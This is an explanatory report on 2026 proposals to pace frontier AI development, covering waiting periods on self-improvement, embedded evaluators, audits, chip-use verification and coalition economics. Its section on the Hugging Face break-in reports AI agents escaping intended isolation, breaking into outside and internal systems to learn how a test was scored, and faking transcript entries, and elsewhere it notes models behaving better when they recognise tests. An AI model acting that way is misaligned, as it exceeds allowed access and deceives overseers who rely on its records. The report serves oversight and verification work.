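On 3 September, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model, and the lead sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called recent incidents a "warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

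In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that training and technical progress would continue, but that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators should confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, the democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments. The first step is the only one Anthropic could take alone, and it promised to do so immediately.

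The leaders of the rival companies endorsed more than they promised.

| Leader | Position on slowing down together | Specific promise in September |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed the three-step plan | Embedded evaluators |
| Altman, OpenAI | Supported pacing despite significant costs | Embedded evaluators |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Supported the direction, with details to work out | No rate or date |
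| Musk, SpaceXAI | Endorsed the proposal | No rate or date |
| Zuckerberg, Meta | Opposed a coordinated slowdown | None on speed |

Altman's reply was the most informative about pace. According to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), he wrote that progress would remain rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He explained that monitoring and safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) have significant costs. By this definition, OpenAI is pacing whenever it does safety work that takes time. Outsiders cannot know how fast it would have gone without that work, so they could not show that it had broken its word.

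OpenAI had gone a little further on policy a few days before Amodei's essay. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company would push for compatible international rules on when developers should slow down or stop, even if that slowed progress in its own models. The promise is to argue for rules, so the company's lobbying is the obvious way to test it. According to Axios, New York legislator Alex Bores complained that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts.

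### The speed limit in Amodei's November essay

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into five principles for American legislation. Two of them are about speed.

One proposal from Amodei would slow recursive self-improvement through a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a significantly more capable frontier model to make later models more capable, and a qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei chose this method because self-improvement has no clear starting point. AI companies have used their models for years to filter data or make chips run more efficiently, which worries few people. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which Amodei thinks no company should do. A waiting period allows the ordinary uses but delays them for each new model.

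The other principle would let the government block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security" (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This would pause a particular model until its developer made those improvements. It is harder to apply than a waiting period because officials would have to judge whether the safeguards are good enough instead of just counting days. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects unavoidable disputes because the science of risk assessment is so immature.

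Anthropic's own 14-day wait is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, though he said it could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, but most accounts, including Ortutay's, describe a delay in training. The difference matters because a company that only holds back releases can keep using better models internally.

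Estimates of how much time these steps gain vary widely. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. If nothing progressed during each 14-day wait, the waits would gain 84 days in total, which Häggström considers absurdly little.

Lifland's forecasting model gives an even smaller figure. It measures the delay to two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

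| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

During a wait, a developer can keep working with older models and its own staff, which probably explains much of the gap between Lifland's estimate of weeks and Häggström's figure of 84 days. In Lifland's model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by even less, only two or three days, because Anthropic's research continues and the training run can start in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait covers every small improvement to a model.

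OpenAI proposed its shared limits on AI's abilities on the same day as Amodei's essay. Both companies favour common rules, but Anthropic's waiting period would restrict what a developer does with a new model for a fixed time, however capable the model is, while OpenAI's proposal would restrict how capable the model may be. OpenAI does not appear to have adopted a waiting period of its own, and Anthropic's is so short that OpenAI would have to do little to match it.

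### Has any developer slowed down?

OpenAI and Anthropic have certainly lost time on some projects to their pauses and delays, but both companies kept producing major advances. OpenAI released Astra within weeks of its summer pause. On 6 September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and two days later it revealed that a stronger, unreleased model had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics. METR had calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the company progressed at nearly twice the normal rate in the summer. A developer can lose several weeks and still move faster than it did a year earlier if AI is speeding up the rest of its work.

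Even a real slowdown of this size would be hard to detect from outside. In Anthropic's June essay, Favaro and Clark reported that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete was doubling about every four months. On that trend, if a developer falls six weeks behind schedule, the longest tasks its model can reliably complete will be about 21 percent shorter than they would otherwise have been. METR might well miss such a difference, because it had already found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Anthropic's latest delay also cannot have affected any finished model by early December, because it applies to a model the company has not started to pretrain.

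There is good evidence of interruptions at individual companies but no good evidence that the frontier as a whole is advancing more slowly. Developers could make it easier to tell whether the frontier is slowing by giving outside evaluators their training schedules in advance, so that the evaluators could compare actual start dates with the planned ones.

### The case for slowing together

The case depends on four premises:

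1. Extra time is useful now.
2. Developers would use it for safety.
3. Their rivals would slow down too.
4. Those who slowed down would not lose their lead to those who did not.

Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant extent, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models show the faults researchers want to fix, and he believes an extra year or two spent improving alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

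Sceptics doubt that there is an emergency. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, expects AI to keep progressing but does not see self-improvement as a "game changer". The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) disputes that self-improving software will lead to an autonomous, all-powerful system. If the sceptics are right, a long slowdown would delay medical and economic benefits for little gain. Amodei takes the harm of delay seriously, since his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But the case for a short delay does not depend on AI becoming all-powerful, because existing models broke into outside companies in July and their makers had not learned how to prevent it.

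Lifland objects that a year or two is far too short. He thinks it will take many years to learn, with high confidence, how to align AI that far exceeds human ability. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind China. Häggström compares the situation to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a driver should stop rather than just slow down. The comparison is persuasive only if the danger is close and developers have no way to see it coming. Amodei's plan relies on evaluators detecting the danger in time, and evaluators already struggle to make tests that keep up with the models.

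Neither the waiting period nor the training delay requires developers to use the extra time for safety work. During a 14-day wait, capability researchers can design the next experiment, and during a six-week training delay they can improve the recipe for the next model. Ideas and chips can also accumulate during a pause and cause a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends, a problem researchers call an overhang. OpenAI's failure to give its superintelligence team the promised 20 percent of its computing power is a reason to put commitments to safety work in writing. An agreement could reserve the chips freed by a delayed run for alignment and security work, and let evaluators check how the company used them.

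**Whether rivals would also pause.** Given Zuckerberg's opposition, a voluntary agreement would probably not include every leading American company. Anthropic argues that a developer can pause alone immediately, but that this would mostly change who is in front. Häggström replies that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. He is among those who want developers to "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against that strategy in November, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, criticised his argument.

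In September, the resignation of a single Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, helped set off a national debate, so governments might act if a leading developer stopped entirely, even if its rivals continued. But they might also do nothing, and the company would then have given up its influence over those rivals.

A short delay is much less risky. Parekh noted that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading after Amodei announced the two measures. This suggests that investors did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, though one morning's price is weak evidence.

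Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected a pause in September because "the Chinese won't pause", adding that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. His objection is strong if an American slowdown would outlast the country's lead over China, but weak if the delay is only a few weeks. Lifland also doubts that the lead is long enough, but he concludes that the United States needs an agreement with China. Amodei hopes to gain time without one, partly through export controls.

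### Who benefits, and who decides

Other critics distrust the people making the proposal. David Sacks, Trump's adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wished and to stop asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He wants to discipline AI developers through product liability, which makes companies pay for harm from defective products, rather than through a system of government approval. Sacks also portrayed the alarm as a political ploy by major companies and suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated" (Hallas, 2026, *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*).

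The underlying worry is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to keep out competitors. This worry is reasonable for approval systems, because a large company can afford lawyers and auditors that a small one cannot, and can lobby the officials who make the decisions. It applies much less to a waiting period like Anthropic's, which covers only models that advance the frontier. Such a rule restrains the leader but lets a company that is catching up use its newest model immediately. Amodei's proposed wording for law is broader, covering any frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, and would protect challengers less clearly.

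Liability is also a limited substitute for regulation, because companies pay only after the harm, if they can pay at all. In his November essay, Amodei supported keeping existing liability alongside new regulation. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital but not enough on its own. Even so, Sacks is right that nothing in the companies' case for regulation prevents them from slowing down before they get it.

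It is also debatable whether companies should set the pace at all. A slowdown agreed on by four chief executives would delay new medicines as well as new dangers for billions of people who had no say in it. But the same executives already make that decision for everyone when they choose to go fast. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who supported the July statement, wrote that the company itself has said decisions about pace belong to democratic processes, and that voters and legislators cannot make them without better information about training and internal use. Amodei likewise wants slower development partly to give the public time to deliberate. Companies could respect both concerns by agreeing only to a short delay with a fixed end date, publishing what they learn during it, and leaving any extension to legislators.

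## Checking that rivals keep their commitments

A rival gains little from even a short delay with a fixed end date if it cannot tell whether the delay took place. Verification means gathering evidence of whether another party is keeping a commitment. Some commitments are much easier to check than others, and the table starts with those that outsiders can check most easily.

| Promise | What a checker has to observe | What outsiders can see without help |
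|---|---|---|
| Run certain tests | Dated test records and results | A good deal once the model is on sale, because they can repeat many of the tests |
| Stay under a cap on computing power | How many chips the developer uses, and for how long | Data centres and power lines, but not what the chips are doing |
| Protect model weights | Access controls, networks and staff habits | Almost nothing until a theft or an escape |
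| Pause training | That no forbidden run is under way anywhere | Almost nothing until the next model appears |
| Limit AI's share of AI research | Who or what had the ideas, wrote the code and ran the experiments | Nothing reliable |

The order in the middle of the ranking is debatable. Security commitments rank as easier to check than a pause because an inspector can visit a site and test its security, whereas confirming a pause requires ruling out training runs at every site, including rented ones.

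Developers find it hard to measure automated research even in their own companies, and a rival would usually have less evidence to work with. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its models posed very little risk of catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff, because most of its tests had become too easy for its models. METR (2026) did not think Anthropic's report adequately supported its conclusion.

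### How likely detection has to be

Verification does not have to catch every breach. Suppose that, compared with keeping its promise, a developer gains g by cheating if nobody notices and loses L if somebody does. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth (1 − p)g − pL on average. This is negative when

p > g/(g + L).

With g = 10 and L = 40, the chance of detection must exceed 10/50, or 20 percent, to deter cheating. At 10 percent, a developer that cheats gains 5 points on average, and at 30 percent it loses 5.

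If discovery brings only a week of bad press, a loss of 5 points, the threshold rises to 67 percent. If L stays at 40 but the prize grows to 160 because self-improving AI seems close, the threshold rises to 80 percent. Slow detection also makes cooperation harder to sustain, as it does in repeated games.

False accusations also raise the threshold. If an inspector wrongly accuses an honest developer with probability f, that developer expects to lose fL, so the probability of detection must exceed (g + fL)/(g + L) to deter cheating. With f at 10 percent, the 20 percent threshold rises to 28 percent.

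Several weak methods can be enough when combined. If an audit has a 10 percent chance of finding a breach, an employee has an 8 percent chance of reporting it, and chip records have a 5 percent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one of them exposes the breach is 21 percent, assuming the three are independent.

### Published reports and outside audits

The easiest way to check on a rival is to read what it publishes about its tests and safeguards. In California, a developer can be penalized if what it publishes is materially false. But a report can be accurate and still leave out something important. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that the private version, which METR read, put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure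 could plausibly be higher, so readers of the public version had reason to be more confident than Anthropic was that the figure was below two.

Anthropic has also used its own AI to look for such gaps. It gave a copy of Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether a draft risk report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a disclosure of the model's conflict of interest, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such a review could help an honest company catch its mistakes, but a rival has little reason to trust a company's own model.

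In an outside audit, someone other than the developer examines the evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that publication alone cannot establish whether a developer's safety claims are accurate, because many details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret. However, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get restricted access to models, little information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means. The White House accord's outside auditors could face the same limits.

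Some models behave better when they recognise a test, and more time for testing would not solve this problem. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that studies deception by AI models, considers it a threat to understanding the models' risks. An auditor can still confirm that a developer ran the tests it promised, but this behaviour makes a good result weaker evidence that the model will behave well in use.

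### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator stays at the company, unlike an ordinary auditor, who leaves after the audit. Amodei described embedding evaluators as the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He also wants them to report incidents.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. The team has six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have desks and company equipment in Anthropic's offices, and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, the non-profit behind the virology test, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they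 assess or depend on it financially.

Anthropic cannot veto publication of METR's findings. It can require METR to remove information in categories defined beforehand, and it decides what belongs in those categories, but METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report under earlier, much weaker terms. That review relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked its publication, though Anthropic did not remove anything.

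The first results under the new terms came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove information that could speed up other developers. METR published a table describing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check the reasoning.

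Anthropic has not announced any power for METR to stop Anthropic's work. If the evaluators found that Anthropic had used a new model for research on the third day of its 14-day wait, they could presumably publish that finding, but they could not stop researchers from using the model. Under the deterrence condition, the evaluators raise the probability of detection, but others would have to impose any penalty.

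### Have other developers followed?

OpenAI took a partial step towards outside checking on 16 November, when it signed agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, studying whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

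OpenAI gives each of them what it considers necessary for the task, which can include unfinished models, source code, training data and conversations with staff. Apollo cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-like access Altman promised in September. The criticism is fair, because an assessor with an agreed question and an end date may answer that question well and still miss a breach elsewhere in the company. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI do not appear to have announced even this limited access, although Google and Meta let METR test internal models in early 2026. At present, an agreement between any two of these companies would include at least one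 party without evaluators who can look wherever they choose.

### The comparison with bank supervisors

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners who work inside large American banks. The two groups have similar office arrangements but very different legal positions.

| | Examiners at a large national bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Law | Anthropic's permission |
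| Access | Whatever records they demand | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors |
| Funding | Fees that banks must pay | METR's policy is to take no payment from companies it assesses |
| Findings | Mostly confidential | Public, with redactions |
| Power | Their agency can order changes, impose fines and remove managers | None announced |

Rivals and the public can read METR's conclusions, which gives it one advantage over the examiners, but it is weaker in most other respects. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, too many ties to the industry and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its people have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

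The point about authority is hard to answer. The point about independence is less decisive, because METR has publicly contradicted Anthropic twice this year, over the February report and over whether the company had crossed its own threshold for automated research. Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that problems get fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against it. They had seen many of the problems but had not forced the bank to fix them in time.

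### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face break-in

The investigation into the break-in that OpenAI's agents carried out in July is the best available test of what outsiders with access can find out. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

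The investigators reconstructed the event in detail from the agents' messages to one another and about 1,300 transcripts of what agents did and thought. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have aimed mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. To check how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the relevant messages.

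The investigators did not have this evidence at first. OpenAI initially planned a two-day visit and gave them about 285 transcripts that it had selected. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and provided a much fuller set, which led them to revise their report substantially. OpenAI deserves credit for this further access, which it was not obliged to give.

Other limits remained:

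- OpenAI set the period, which ended on 13 July, so the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems was out of scope. So were its safeguards, its planned repairs and the way training had produced the behaviour.
- The investigators could not run the model behind about 95 percent of the agents, because OpenAI had locked it away.
- They could request data from OpenAI's systems but could not search those systems themselves.
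- There was far too much material to read, so they relied on AI agents to analyse it. These agents ran on a model that had itself taken part in the break-in, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.
- At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked. All the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious, but a better one might have escaped them.

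According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough investigation would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff and searches of the training data. Even that access would mainly help explain an event the company had already admitted. An inspector checking an agreement has the harder job of finding an event the company wants to hide, without knowing which week or which model to look at.

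### Dependence and trade secrets

METR has been unusually frank about how much it relies on the companies' goodwill. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and explains that any of the four could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These concessions were reasonable for a pilot study, but the parties to an agreement need such comparisons. Wijk and colleagues likewise admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

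A legal right of entry would reduce this dependence. Amodei wants legislation to require embedded evaluators, and Anthropic has given itself until 15 December to propose how governments could support the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

It would still be unclear what evaluators may reveal about methods that rivals could copy. Evaluators can also leak secrets by accident. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, then probed its systems in May and failed to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that works inside several rivals is a particularly attractive target. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) notes that security concerns make many developers hesitant to give outsiders deep access.

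Evaluators disagree about how to proceed. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise to verify. She wants outside investigators to publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can judge it and rival companies can learn from it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to confirm or refute.

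The best way to check a commitment depends on what was promised. Whether a model is safe enough is a scientific question, and a verdict without the supporting evidence is worth little. But a trusted evaluator can confirm with a yes or no whether a company started a training run above a certain size before 1 January, without revealing how the company trains its models. Rivals who want to protect their secrets should therefore prefer agreements about dates, sizes and access, even though these are only indirectly related to safety.

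### Staff who report breaches

Employees can report violations that visitors miss, because a large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. If 100 employees know about a forbidden run and each independently has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 39 percent, well above the 20 percent threshold. If the company lets only ten people know, the chance falls to 5 percent. Employees with valuable shares may also be reluctant to report anything that would lower the share price.

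California's SB 53 forbids large developers to punish safety staff who report catastrophic dangers or violations of the act, and requires an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It does not clearly protect an engineer who reveals only that the company broke a promise to a competitor, and telling the competitor directly might disclose trade secrets. An agreement could name an outside evaluator to receive reports and require every party to waive confidentiality for those reports. Staff reports will become a less reliable check as AI takes over more of the work, because fewer people will need to know about a violation.

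### Records of chip use and hardware attestation

Developers and cloud companies already log which jobs run on which chips, for scheduling and billing. Even if nobody reports a violation, an inspector could compare these logs with the developer's declared activities. Suppose an agreement bans any training run above 10²⁶ operations, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. With 100,000 chips, a forbidden run takes about 29 days. A developer that hides 10,000 chips from the inspector needs about 290 days for the same run, so the logs can be useful even if they miss some chips.

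The logs are less useful for telling one kind of work from another. Much of reinforcement learning consists of a model producing answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Using AI to write research code looks similar too. Improvements in method do not show up in the logs either. No frontier developer appears to share such logs with its rivals or with an inspector acting for them. Cloud companies hold some of the logs, so they could also act as enforcers.

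Hardware attestation is meant to prevent a dishonest developer from altering its logs. A chip signs a statement about its own condition with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Nvidia's data-centre chips have been able to do this since the H100, released in 2022. The statement shows that the chip is genuine and runs approved low-level software, which helps customers protect their data on rented machines. It does not identify the model or show whether the chip is training it.

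In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check a developer's account of how it trained a model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would hand over a record of the training, and an inspector would rerun short stretches of it to see whether they led from one snapshot to the next. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them and protected channels for whistleblowers. Together these might let states verify rules on large-scale AI, but Baker and colleagues caution that many of the technologies still have to be built or tested against determined cheating. A developer could also defeat any of the chip-based methods by using chips the inspector does not know about.

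### Telling a slowdown from an ordinary delay

Complete records would show when a training run began but not why it began late. Runs can be delayed because chips arrive late, power connections take longer than planned or test runs fail. When Anthropic moved its next pretraining run from November to January, an outsider could not have told whether the company was making a sacrifice or had missed a deadline. Comparing the actual start with a schedule submitted in advance would help, and an embedded evaluator could also check whether the chips for the run were ready and what they were used for instead. But a company that expects credit for delays has a reason to schedule runs unrealistically early and then miss the dates.

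Limits on the rate of progress are even harder to check. The evaluators at Anthropic had far better access than any rival could expect, yet METR reports that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to combine them. If an agreement set the limit at twice the normal rate, a measured rate of 1.97 times normal would let the company claim it was under the limit and its rivals claim it was over. An inspector in that position will make false accusations, miss real breaches, or both.

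Promises are easier to check when they don't depend on what would otherwise have happened. To check Anthropic's 14-day wait, an evaluator needs to know only when the company finished training a model and when researchers first used it to improve later ones. The agreement would have to define both events, because a model is often useful for research before its training formally ends, and a company could use a nearly finished version before it starts counting the 14 days.

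## Developers who do not take part

Even if evaluators can check a promise perfectly, it binds only the developers who made it. The others stay out for different reasons, and what might bring them in depends on the reason.

A free-rider prefers to stay outside an agreement because it can benefit from the members' restraint or research without giving anything up. US security agencies accuse Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, of doing something similar by training on the outputs of American models. Other developers would join on different terms. Zuckerberg opposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, but two weeks later Meta signed the White House accord, which leaves each company in charge of its own controls. Open-weight developers may also need different terms. Amazon, which makes the leading American open-weight model, Ergo, could agree to test a model before release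 but could not promise to withdraw one that people have already downloaded.

Some developers cannot take part. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, which excludes most American startups, however careful they are. Chinese laboratories face a political barrier. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the US president rejected cooperation despite progress at his summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping.

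Z.AI, formerly Zhipu AI, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The US government put it on a trade blacklist in January 2025, and US security agencies now accuse it of copying American models. The Americans have not made Z.AI a fair offer to take part, so it is unclear from this record whether it would refuse one.

### Why large coalitions achieve little

Economists know this problem from cartels, whose members hold back output to raise the price while producers outside the cartel sell as much as they can at the higher price. In the early 1980s Saudi Arabia, a member of the oil exporters' cartel OPEC, cut its production from about 10 million barrels a day to under 4 million to support the price. Producers outside OPEC expanded theirs, and Saudi Arabia abandoned the cuts in 1985.

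A coalition is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In 1994 the economist Scott Barrett applied this test to environmental treaties. He found that only small coalitions are stable when cooperation could achieve a great deal, and that large ones are stable mainly when there is little to gain.

A simplified example with ten developers shows why some may stay out of an agreement. Each developer that restrains itself loses 10 points but makes AI safer for all ten, whether or not they take part. Suppose this extra safety is worth 4 points to each of them. Two restrained developers would each gain 8 points and lose 10, so they would not go ahead, but three would each gain 12. None of the three would leave, because the other two would then stop restraining themselves too. A fourth developer has no reason to join, since it gets 12 points outside the agreement and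 would get 16 − 10 = 6 inside. If the extra safety is worth only 1.2 points to each developer, restraint makes participants better off only when at least nine take part.

| | Safety worth 4 points each | Safety worth 1.2 points each |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the stable coalition | 3 | 9 |
| Gain for each member | 2 | 0.8 |
| Gain for each outsider | 12 | 10.8 |
| Total gain | 90 | 18 |
| Total gain if all ten took part | 300 | 20 |

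Negotiators can also attract more members by asking less of them, and Barrett later showed that a broad, shallow treaty can be the best available. The White House accord seems to fit this pattern, since it includes most of the leading American companies and doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, though Trump's dislike of regulation may explain the lack of a limit just as well.

Barrett's result is a little less discouraging for AI than for the climate, because few companies work at the frontier and a coalition of three or four could include much of it. But AI developers may have a stronger reason to stay out, since a developer that doesn't join a slowdown might take the lead, while a country outside a climate treaty mostly saves money.

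### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a coalition is six months ahead and halves its speed while outsiders keep their pace. Every month the coalition makes half a month's progress and the outsiders make a full month's, so they catch up after 12 months. In general, a lead of L months lasts

T = L/(1 − s),

where s is the coalition's speed as a fraction of the outsiders'. At three-quarters speed the six-month lead lasts 24 months, and in a complete pause it lasts six. In all three cases the coalition has delayed its own progress by exactly six months when the outsiders draw level. The lead is a budget, which the members can spend quickly or slowly.

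But outsiders get part of their speed from the leaders. They read the leaders' papers, write code with the leaders' models and train on those models' outputs. If a share d of their speed depends on the coalition's speed, they slow down when the coalition does, and the lead lasts L/((1 − d)(1 − s)). The table shows how many months outsiders take to catch up with a coalition that halves its speed.

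| Share of outsiders' speed that depends on the leaders | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 9-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 25% | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| 50% | 12 | 24 | 36 |
| 75% | 24 | 48 | 72 |

This still treats the share as fixed, but outsiders probably have less to copy as they get closer. Suppose they make 40 percent of normal progress alone, and copying adds 10 percentage points for each month they are behind. They stay six months behind a coalition at full speed. If the coalition drops to half speed, the gap shrinks towards one month but never closes, because the outsiders' own progress, at 40 percent, is slower than the coalition's 50 percent. If they make 70 percent of normal progress alone and copying adds 5 points for each month behind, they close the same six-month gap with the half-speed coalition in about 18 months.

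The most important question is therefore how fast outsiders would advance if they had nobody to copy. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) make a similar point in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They ask what the gap between Chinese and American models would be if American companies slowed down, and they separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it derives from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models.

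### How far behind the outsiders are

The shortest current estimate of the lead is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put open-weight and proprietary models on a common scale. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. A coalition with a 93-day lead could run at half speed for only about six months before fully independent outsiders caught up. However, Raschka compared public models and notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

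The gap may be about to grow. Parekh describes a lead of three to six months growing to nine as Washington and the American laboratories try to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation at the same time. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both nine-month figures are expectations about the effect of new restrictions.

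China's disadvantage in computing power is much larger. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimated the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. They put its working chips at the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and they expect the site to remain far behind until at least 2028. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, also from Epoch AI, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

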